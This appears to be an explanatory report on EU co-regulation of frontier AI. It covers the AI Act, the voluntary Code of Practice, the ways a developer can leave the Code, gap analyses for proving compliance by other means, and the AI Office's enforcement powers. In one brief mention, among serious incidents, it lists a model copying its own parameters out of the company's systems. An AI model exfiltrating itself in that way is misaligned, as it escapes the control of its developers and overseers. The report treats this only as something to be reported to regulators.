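# What happens when a frontier AI developer exits a co-regulatory safety regime

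## What a co-regulatory safety regime is and how a developer can leave it

Under co-regulation, the law sets binding duties, a code drawn up with industry describes how to meet them, and a public authority supervises. The European Union supervises the most capable AI models this way. Its AI Act of 2024 contains the duties, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) sets out measures by which a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, so a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence) can decline to sign it or leave it later, but the Act still applies. A developer exits when the Code stops binding it or when it stops doing what it agreed to by signing.

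EU food law treats restaurants in much the same way. It requires them to control the hazards in their kitchens. A trade association may write a guide to good practice, covering details such as how cold to keep the fridge and how often to record the temperature, and the national authority checks the guide. A restaurant that follows the guide has an easy inspection. One that stops following it may also pass, but the owner has to convince the inspector that another method keeps the food safe. The same law applies to both restaurants if customers fall ill.

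Under direct regulation, by contrast, a legislature or an agency writes the detailed rule, as with a speed limit, so there is no separate code for a company to leave. Under self-regulation, companies make promises that no authority can enforce. Executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed such a pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts the pledge's lack of legal force with EU rules, under which the same companies face fines of up to 3% of global turnover. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French safety group CeSIA's objection that the call lacks enforcement power. A company that leaves either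 pledge has no further obligations under it, whereas leaving the Code still leaves a company subject to the AI Act. Most of the difficulty in judging an exit comes from these remaining legal obligations.

### The Act, the Code and the AI Office

The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, classes the Code as "a co-regulatory instrument". The Code's underlying duties are in two Articles of the AI Act. Article 53 applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. These companies, called providers, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

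Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models, which are capable enough to endanger the public on a large scale. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

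The Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters serve Article 53 and concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter serves Article 55 and matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider documents its model. The Copyright chapter includes rules for the programs that collect training data from the web. Signatories, the companies that have signed the Code or one or more of its chapters, must honour robots.txt, the common file that tells such programs which pages to skip. They must also honour other suitable machine-readable signals, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

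The gap between a duty and a measure is widest in the Safety and Security chapter. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risk. The chapter's Commitment 8 also requires the provider to decide who inside the company is responsible for that risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must define and assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Act has no such list, so a provider could in principle satisfy Article 55 with a different division of labour, but it would then have to show that this division works.

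The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, oversees compliance with both texts. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the wording in force since the summer of 2026. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. National authorities may ask the Commission to act but cannot act in its place. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor how providers comply, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice".

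The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described 2 August 2026 as the day Brussels became the world's top AI regulator. Models already on sale in August 2025 have a two-year grace period, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). So until August 2027, a developer that leaves may have to comply fully for its new models but not yet for its old ones.

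### Why governments choose this form

Speed is the main reason. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and the EU's legislators adopted it in 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Changing the Act requires another regulation from the Parliament and the Council, such as the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. To change the Code, the AI Office can convene the parties and propose a new text. In its published answers to questions about the Code, the European Commission promises a review at least every two years, which is faster than legislation but still slow compared with the companies' release schedules. The drafters seem to have known this, since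 they wrote into the Safety and Security chapter that signatories should interpret it by its purpose because of "the rapid pace of AI development".

Another reason for using a code is that the companies that train these models know better than any ministry which tests are feasible and what they cost, and a code lets officials draw on that knowledge. It also gives the companies a good deal of influence. According to Andrews, a group of members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at a late stage, and that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had no say in it. Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the Act through Parliament, said the providers had won important concessions, "so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code".

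The Code's flexibility gives signatories repeated occasions to reconsider whether to stay, because the Commission will invite them to sign each updated version. A law and its amendments, by contrast, bind a company whether or not it agrees. The Commission does not explain in its answers what happens to a signatory that declines the new text.

### Who has signed and who has not

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that have not signed.

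The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's health. About 26 companies signed at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission listed 28 on 17 April 2026, but by 1 August its list had shrunk to the present 21. One company had joined the list and eight had disappeared from it: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The Commission's page doesn't explain why. The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have removed companies that turned out not to provide a general-purpose model. None of them is a frontier developer, and losing all eight matters less for the safety of advanced models than losing OpenAI or Google alone would.

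Meta's refusal is the best-known exit so far. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced it on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the Code brings "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) also reported. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reported that he cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Kaplan also gave an economic reason, arguing that the overreach would throttle the development and deployment of AI models in Europe.

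In the passages the press quoted, Kaplan did not point to a particular measure, so the charge of overreach is hard to test. The official answer, which Technology's Legal Edge also gives, is that the Code is voluntary and not meant to impose anything new. That is correct about the law, but a company that signs does take on specific commitments that the Act leaves open, such as the four risk responsibilities. The Computer & Communications Industry Association made the same complaint as Meta when the Code came out.

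Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is stronger than its critics usually allow. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code's publication, the Commission was still issuing a legal analysis of how to interpret one commitment in the Safety and Security chapter. Even some of the Code's critics in Parliament found that it created legal uncertainty, although they thought it too narrow and Meta thought it too broad. But uncertainty is not obviously a reason to stay out, because a company outside the Code has to work out for itself what Articles 53 and 55 require, with less guidance than a signatory has.

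Google had similar worries but signed. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said it remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe, but that the final text was closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first one had been. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported in August 2026 that Meta had accepted the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content. A company's objections in principle therefore do not predict very well which codes it will sign.

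### Five ways out

A developer has five ways to leave, and they differ in how much they release it from.

| Way out | What the developer can stop doing | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Code | Following any of the Code's measures | Every duty in the AI Act that applies to its models, with its own proof of compliance |
| Signing in part | Following the measures in the chapters it left out | The chapters it signed, and its own proof for the duties behind the others |
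| Withdrawing the signature | Following the Code's measures from then on | The same as a developer that refused |
| Staying on paper without performing | Nothing | Everything in the Code and in the Act |
| Market withdrawal | Meeting the Act's duties for models it no longer offers in the EU | The duties for any model it still offers there, and an answer for past breaches |

A developer that refuses to sign the Code must show that it complies with the Act by other means, which the Act calls "alternative adequate means". According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement against companies that have signed will focus on whether they follow the Code. A developer that refuses gives up that focus and should expect the AI Office to ask it for more information.

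The Commission confirmed in July 2025 that companies could choose which chapters to sign, but that a company cannot rely on a chapter it has not signed (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers told they can opt out*). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. On systemic risk, it is in the same position as OpenAI and Google. A frontier developer that signed everything except Safety and Security would still appear on a public list of signatories without being bound by any of the safety measures, so an outsider should first check which chapters a company has signed.

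Withdrawal is the simplest step on paper. The European Commission's entire answer on the point is "Yes, a signatory may withdraw their signature to the Code at any time", with no mention of a notice period or a duty to give reasons. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have withdrawn. Every large developer on the April 2026 signatory list was still there in September. The EU therefore has no experience yet of how the AI Office treats a frontier developer that has left the Code, and the closest precedents come from other codes and industries.

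A quiet exit, in which a company remains a signatory but stops carrying out its commitments, does not release it from any obligation, though it saves money until someone notices. The Commission initially made such exits harder to spot by promising to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. This was reasonable because the Code was new and some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to build, but that justification weakens with every month. Some signatories make it easier for outsiders to check what they are doing. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. A company's own account is weak evidence that it is keeping its commitments, but it gives outsiders specific statements to compare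 with what the company later does.

Market withdrawal means ceasing to offer a model or service in a jurisdiction, or never launching it there. It is the only one of the five that lifts the Act's duties as well as the Code's, because the Act's duties attach to putting a model on the EU market. Refusing the Code does not require leaving the market, though people often confuse the two. Sixteen months after Meta refused the Code, the Commission confirmed on 30 November 2026 that Meta had told it of the upcoming EU launch of Muse, the company's new AI agent, according to Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*.

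### When leaving pays

A simple rule helps to compare these cases. Let C be the cost that a developer saves by leaving, A the cost of proving compliance another way, E the extra expected penalties, and R the loss of reputation and business. The developer gains from leaving when

C > A + E + R

C is smaller than it looks because a developer has to do much of what the Code contains anyway under Articles 53 and 55, or would do it for its own reasons. C includes only what the Code adds, namely measures stricter than the Act requires, releases that those measures delay, and the legal risk of having made specific promises. E is also a difference, equal to the expected penalty outside the Code minus the expected penalty inside it, where an expected penalty is the size of a fine multiplied by its probability.

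Suppose, using invented figures, that following the Code costs a developer €50 million a year, of which the Act would require €40 million anyway. Then C is €10 million. Proving compliance another way costs €4 million, and customers' preference for a signatory reduces profit by €5 million. A fine of 3% of the developer's €20 billion turnover would be €600 million. If leaving raises the yearly chance of such a fine by half a percentage point, E is €3 million and the right-hand side is €12 million, which is more than C, so the developer does better to stay. If leaving raises the chance by only a tenth of a point, E is €0.6 million and the right-hand side is €9.6 million, which is less than C, so the developer does better to leave.

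With these figures, the decision depends on how likely the developer thinks a fine is, and that depends on how well the AI Office can do its job. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. If the critics are right, E is currently low for every developer, and keeping them in the regime depends mostly on A and R.

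The rule also distinguishes the five ways of leaving. With a partial signature, the developer can apply the rule to each chapter and drop only the expensive one. In a quiet exit, A is close to zero because the company still presents itself as a signatory, and R stays at zero until someone finds out. This makes a quiet exit the most tempting option for a company that expects weak monitoring. In a market withdrawal, C grows to include the cost of complying with the Act itself, A falls to zero, and R grows to include all the profit from European customers.

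A company with thorough safety practices of its own has a low C, since it would keep most of the measures anyway, and a low A, since it has little to explain. Its decision therefore depends mainly on E and R, and R can be zero or negative. When the Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to the news service MLex. An American developer that values goodwill in Washington might therefore count a public refusal as a gain. Meta and Google made similar complaints about the Code but came to opposite decisions. This would make sense if their costs differed more than their opinions, but neither has published figures for those costs.

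## Checking whether the developer complies by other means

A developer outside the Code has to prove that it meets the EU AI Act, and an official has to judge the proof. The Act gives them very little guidance, because the rule is a single sentence in *Article 53*, which *Article 55* repeats almost word for word for systemic-risk models. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the Commission has requested) "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

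The word "demonstrate" puts the burden of proof on the developer. Neither Article defines "adequate", sets the Commission a deadline or makes a release wait for the result, so a model may be on sale before the Commission has finished assessing it. The Articles are clearer about what the means must be adequate for, which is meeting the duties in the first paragraph of each Article. A developer can therefore fall short of one of the Code's measures without breaking the law, and much of the assessor's work is distinguishing departures from the Code from breaches of the law.

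### What the developer hands over

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out most of the procedure, and its *General FAQ* on the Code repeats it. The developer reports the measures it has implemented to the AI Office and explains how they ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis", which compares its practices with each measure in the Code.

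After that, the developer may get more requests than a signatory for information and for access to its models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. These requests can come at any point in a model's life and cover later modifications. The Commission presents them as practical, not punitive, because the AI Office will understand less about how such a company complies and will need more detail. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

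Non-signatories file their reports through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform for documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the web page that explains the filing, says the Guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. A developer therefore doesn't break a rule just by declining to write a gap analysis. It still has to demonstrate compliance, though, and a gap analysis is probably the format that would help an assessor most.

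Developers cannot meet some of the Act's requirements by other means. Every provider must publish its training data summary using the AI Office's template. Every provider of a systemic-risk model must also report serious incidents, which the European Commission (2025) interprets to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. A developer that defined "incident" more narrowly would risk breaching the Act, whether or not it had signed the Code.

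The same procedure applies chapter by chapter, so xAI, a partial signatory, has to follow it for documentation and copyright. Documentation leaves little to dispute, because annexes to the Act list the minimum contents and the Code mainly adds a form and some time limits. For example, signatories have 14 days to answer further questions from companies that build on their models, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters. Copyright leaves more freedom. Article 53 requires a policy that identifies and respects rightsholders' reservations, and under the Code, data-collecting programs do this by obeying robots.txt. xAI could propose another method, but one that ignores robots.txt will miss any reservation a publisher has expressed there.

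### What a signatory gets instead

A signatory also has to show that it complies, but the AI Office assesses it against an agreed standard, the Code. When the European Commission sets a fine, it may count the commitments the signatory has carried out as a mitigating factor. When the Code came out, the Commission also promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways would have.

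The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could in theory follow every measure and still lose a case. *EU AI Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the Code as a way to reduce sanctions but not rule them out. It adds that documents prepared under the Code may help a company defend itself against private claims for damages, which a developer leaving the Code should take into account.

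A signatory must also give the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each new model by the time the model goes on sale. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. A developer that leaves no longer has to submit these documents in that form, but it will have to provide much the same information to explain how it complies by other means.

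### What harmonised standards would change

A harmonised standard would put a developer in a better legal position than either route does now. Under the EU AI Act's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a general-purpose model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's duties, as far as the standard covers them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards, the burden then shifts to public authorities to disprove conformity.

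| | Following the Code | Other adequate means | Following a harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer shows | That it does what it signed | That its own measures satisfy the Act | That it meets the standard |
| Legal effect | Helps to demonstrate compliance | Depends on the Commission's assessment | The law presumes compliance |
| Available for general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Since August 2025 | Not yet |

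Leaving the Code would matter far less once a harmonised standard is in place. A company that dislikes the Code could follow the standard without signing anything and be better protected than today's signatories. The Code would also lose its function, since Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on codes only until a harmonised standard appears. The Commission calls the Code a temporary tool.

That is some way off. The standards in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, not general-purpose models. Even these are late. In October 2025 the two European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The drafting has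 also drawn criticism, including in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026).

For general-purpose models, the Commission decided to try out the Code first. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission may write common specifications itself only if it has first requested a standard and the result is late or poor. An official who receives a notice of withdrawal from the Code in 2027 should therefore plan to assess that developer's own means of compliance for years.

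A developer cannot easily rely on existing international standards instead. It might, for instance, offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission has found that this standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires for high-risk systems, and has asked for a new standard. The AI Office may take a certificate into account, but it still has to check what it covers.

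### A worked gap analysis

Suppose Norvane, a fictional frontier developer, has withdrawn from the Code and files a gap analysis. For each measure in the Code, the assessor has to find the duty in the Act that it supports, work out what it contributes to meeting that duty, and look for evidence that Norvane's substitute contributes as much.

The Code itself contains a test for compliance by other means. Its drafters accepted that a provider might achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means", and thought that such methods deserved wider use. They went further on cybersecurity, where a signatory may replace any listed protection with one that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the change in its model report. The assessor can hold Norvane to the same outcome-based standard, since it would be odd to treat a departure as suspicious when it would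 count as innovation from a signatory.

#### Outside evaluation

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, but the Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators need enough access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, the drafters regard 20 business days as a suitable period for this testing.

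Norvane proposes to do without them. It has doubled its internal test team, which gets 40 business days and full access to the model. Three professors then review the team's written report.

This beats the Code on time and access. But an outside evaluator has no stake in the release and also looks for things the company did not think of. The professors have no stake either, but they read about the tests the team chose to run, so they can't find weaknesses the team didn't test for.

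The assessor can put a rough number on this from Norvane's previous model. Say the internal team found 12 serious weaknesses in it, and outside researchers who tested it after release found 10, of which 6 were already on the team's list. The team had caught 6 of the outsiders' 10, or 60%, and the outsiders had caught 6 of the team's 12, or 50%. If the two groups searched independently, the team alone misses 40% of all weaknesses, while both together miss

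0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%.

The doubled team would have to find 80% of the weaknesses by itself to match a signatory that uses both groups. These figures assume that the two groups find weaknesses independently. The true shares missed are probably higher, because weaknesses that are easy for one group to find tend to be easy for the other. The count of four weaknesses that only the outsiders found does not depend on this assumption.

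So the substitute is not currently equivalent. It might become equivalent if the professors ran their own tests on the unprotected model, or if Norvane showed that the larger team now finds what outsiders used to find.

The assessor should not be stricter with Norvane than with a signatory, though. The Code excuses a signatory from outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed as safe. It also excuses a signatory that searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but that signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission has acknowledged that the market for outside evaluators is still developing, and the AI Office held a workshop on their qualifications and independence. Norvane can use the same excuse if it can show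 that it searched.

#### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. The Code sets four deadlines, depending on the harm, and each runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

Norvane proposes a single, simpler rule. It will send a complete report, with an analysis of the cause, within 10 days after its review board confirms that the model was responsible. The board takes 12 days on average, according to Norvane's records.

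| What the model led to | Deadline in the Code | Norvane's deadline on paper | Norvane's deadline counted from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 10 days | about 22 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 10 days | about 22 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days | about 22 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 10 days | about 22 days |

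On paper, Norvane is slower in two rows, level in one and faster in one, but the last column shows that when the clock starts matters more than how many days it allows. Even without the review board, the faster row doesn't make up for the slower ones. Early warning of a failing power grid lets the authorities stop the damage, and a faster report of damaged property doesn't help them do that.

Norvane's reports would be more complete than a signatory's first report, which may leave out the analysis of causes. That has some value, but signatories provide the same information later under the Code, through updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The assessor should reject this substitute. It could readily accept one in which Norvane sends a short notice within 24 hours of any suspected incident, followed by the fuller reports on the Code's timetable.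 The first notice would contain less than the Code requires, but the authorities would learn of every kind of incident sooner.

#### Who is responsible for risk

The Act leaves Norvane's internal organisation open, whereas the Code requires four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code also describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure, in which a board committee provides oversight, the heads of research or product own the risks, another executive monitors them, and an audit function checks that the process works. The monitoring executive "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities".

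Norvane has no such executive. Its head of research is responsible for the risks, and a council of five people from outside the research and product teams monitors them. Any two council members can stop a release, and only the board can dismiss a member. A board committee receives the council's reports.

The Code's rule is meant to ensure that the person who checks the risk does not gain from ignoring it. The council meets that purpose, and its power to stop a release arguably makes it stronger than a single executive who lacks that power. The assessor would want to see that the council has its own staff, computing power and information, and would ask for minutes of a meeting at which it delayed something. Nobody at Norvane checks whether the council does its job, so assurance is missing. An annual outside audit would provide it.

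A developer has least to gain from leaving the Code on this measure, because the standard arrangement is only one way of fulfilling it and a signatory could defend a council like Norvane's as suited to its own structure. In October 2026 the European Commission published a detailed checklist for this measure, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. The checklist will help the assessor spot what is missing, but it interprets the Code, so an unmet item is a reason to question Norvane and does not by itself establish a breach of the Act.

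### How the check goes wrong

A gap analysis can look complete and still mislead, because the developer writes it and chooses the criteria. Norvane might declare a model safe because it gives useful answers to fewer than 5% of the dangerous chemistry questions in a test that Norvane designed. To check the test, the assessor can ask for it to be run on a version of the model without safeguards. If that version also passes, the test is too easy to pass. The assessor can also ask when Norvane set the 5% limit, since a limit chosen after seeing the results proves very little. The assessor should put these questions to signatories too, because the Code gives them some of the same freedom by letting them define their own risk levels.

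Another fault is that the documents describe intentions. The Commission may have invited this by accident, since its Guidelines call for the measures a company has implemented, but on its filing page it asks non-signatories how they "intend to comply". The usual sign is a polished policy with no dated results. Signatories must include in their model reports at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office is free to ask a non-signatory for the same samples, which a company that never ran the evaluation would not have.

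Sometimes the assessor lacks the staff time to check compliance properly. The Safety and Security chapter has 32 measures. If an official spends three working days on each, reviewing one developer's gap analysis takes 96 working days, or more than four months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The Commission already faces criticism over the resources it puts into enforcement. An overstretched office accepts documents without running tests or asking for access to the model. Officials can recognise this when a file contains only the developer's own evidence. Outsiders see less, but it is a bad sign if a developer reports no follow-up questions months after filing.

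The last fault is that a substitute may protect the public as well as the Code's measure does, but give results that can't be compared with those of rival developers. If five companies measure the risk of help with biological weapons on similar tests and Norvane uses a test of its own, the AI Office can't tell whether Norvane's model is the most dangerous of the six. Nobody has done anything wrong, so the fault is hard to see until two assessors try to rank the models and can't. The AI Office could have Norvane run a single shared test alongside its own. It has a legal argument for insisting, because Article 55 calls for standardised protocols, and an evaluation designed entirely in-house may fall short of the Act as well as the Code.

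All these faults are easier for an official to deal with when a developer has withdrawn than when it refused to sign, because a former signatory has already filed a safety framework and model reports. For its most capable models, the latest report should normally be less than six months old. The official can ask what has changed since then, which is a much narrower question than whether the whole system is adequate.

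### What the proof costs

In the rule for when leaving pays, A was the cost of proving compliance another way, and its value of €4 million a year was invented. This cost can be estimated from its parts, although the inputs are still assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| First gap analysis | 32 measures, 10 working days each, €1,500 a day | €480,000 |
| Updates for new models | Four a year, each a quarter of the first analysis | €480,000 |
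| Extra requests for information | Six a year, 60 working days each | €540,000 |
| Extra model access | Two rounds, €500,000 each for engineers and computing | €1,000,000 |
| Outside lawyers | | €1,000,000 |
| Total | | €3,500,000 |

This is less than 0.02% of turnover for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, but 7% for a company with a turnover of €50 million. The burden the Commission describes is therefore minor for the developers that matter most to safety, but potentially heavy for a small newcomer.

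A delayed launch could change this. The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's verdict before launching, but if it fears an order to recall its model, it may prefer to settle the questions first. If that delays the launch by a week and loses the developer €10 million in profit, A rises to €13.5 million. The developer in the earlier example saved only €10 million by leaving, so the delay alone would cancel that saving.

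A also depends on who is leaving. A former signatory can reuse its old reports and has to argue only about the measures it has dropped, which might halve the first item. The AI Office controls part of A, because it decides how many requests to send.

### What outsiders can see of Meta and xAI

The public does not see a non-signatory's filing unless the company publishes it. EU SEND is a confidential channel, and the Commission must protect trade secrets in what it receives. Outsiders can compare what companies disclose elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, including Meta and xAI, with the Code's rules on outside evaluation.

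The companies in such a comparison have different obligations. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, so it would be breaking a commitment if it skipped outside evaluation without one of the permitted excuses. Because Meta signed nothing, the same omission there would only raise the question of what it does instead to satisfy Article 55. The models compared, Llama 4 and Grok-4, both came out before August 2025, so the grace period for older models may cover them until August 2027.

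Daws's report on OpenAI shows that a company can explain publicly how its practices fit the Code. A company outside the Code could do the same by publishing its gap analysis with the trade secrets removed. Meta, which complained that the Code goes beyond the Act, could also use the analysis to name the measures that do.

### Whether the other route is a real choice

Lawyers have read the arrangement in two ways. Latham & Watkins argue that holding non-signatories to the Code's specific requirements would "undermine the voluntary nature" of the Code. On this view, the option to comply by other means also discourages the drafters from overreaching, because a developer can decline a measure that the Act doesn't support and defend its own solution.

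Paul, Weiss summed up the Commission's Guidelines as "The Code is King". The firm accepted that the Code is voluntary but noted that companies that stay out face closer scrutiny. This comes close to saying that the Code is compulsory in practice, which resembles the US administration's charge in 2025 that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

If the extra burden of not signing is mainly paperwork, it doesn't force the largest developers to sign. Meta can afford a few million euros a year, and it has continued to prepare launches in the EU without signing. Small companies could more plausibly be forced to sign, though few of them train systemic-risk models.

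A better argument against the gap analysis than its cost is that it starts from the Code, so the developer has to explain every departure, even on points the Act doesn't address. Norvane had to justify not using outside evaluators, although Article 55 doesn't mention them. Latham & Watkins themselves expect that the AI Office may, for practical reasons, look for standards comparable to the Code. If the Office treats every departure as a shortfall, the Code in effect becomes binding on companies that refused it, without the Commission adopting the legal act that could give it general validity.

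An assessor can guard against this by recording separately, for each measure, whether the substitute matches the Code and whether it satisfies the Act, and by basing any enforcement only on the second finding. The AI Office will show whether it works this way when a frontier developer offers a substitute that plainly departs from the Code but plausibly meets the Act. If the Office published one substitute it accepted and one it rejected, with its reasons, other developers would learn more about their options than they can from the Guidelines.

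## Enforcing the law against a developer outside the code

The AI Office's enforcement powers come from the Act, so a developer remains subject to them after leaving the Code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to make a provider answer questions, give inspectors access to its model, reduce the model's risks, withdraw the model from the EU market and pay a fine. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

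### The powers in order of escalation

The European Commission's first step is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they say. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, as it may before each of the next two steps.

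If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

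The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the inspection procedure, allows inspectors to request access to a model's source code, hosting infrastructure and weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Inspectors may ask for everything the company's own employees can access. They may also have the company switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare the model for the test. Norvane, the fictional developer from the gap analysis, could refuse to let outside evaluators in before a release and still have to admit the Commission's experts afterwards.

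The third step is to demand changes. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there), reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but in practice they are orders, because a company that ignores one risks a fine.

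Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can therefore act on a missing copyright policy without an evaluation, but usually has to wait for the Office to test the model before it can order stronger defences against misuse. A recall must be necessary and appropriate but doesn't require an evaluation, though a court would probably want to see evidence of comparable weight.

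A dispute can also end in a settlement. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers during the structured dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A developer that left the Code to avoid its commitments might then be legally bound by new ones, though it would have negotiated them for its own models.

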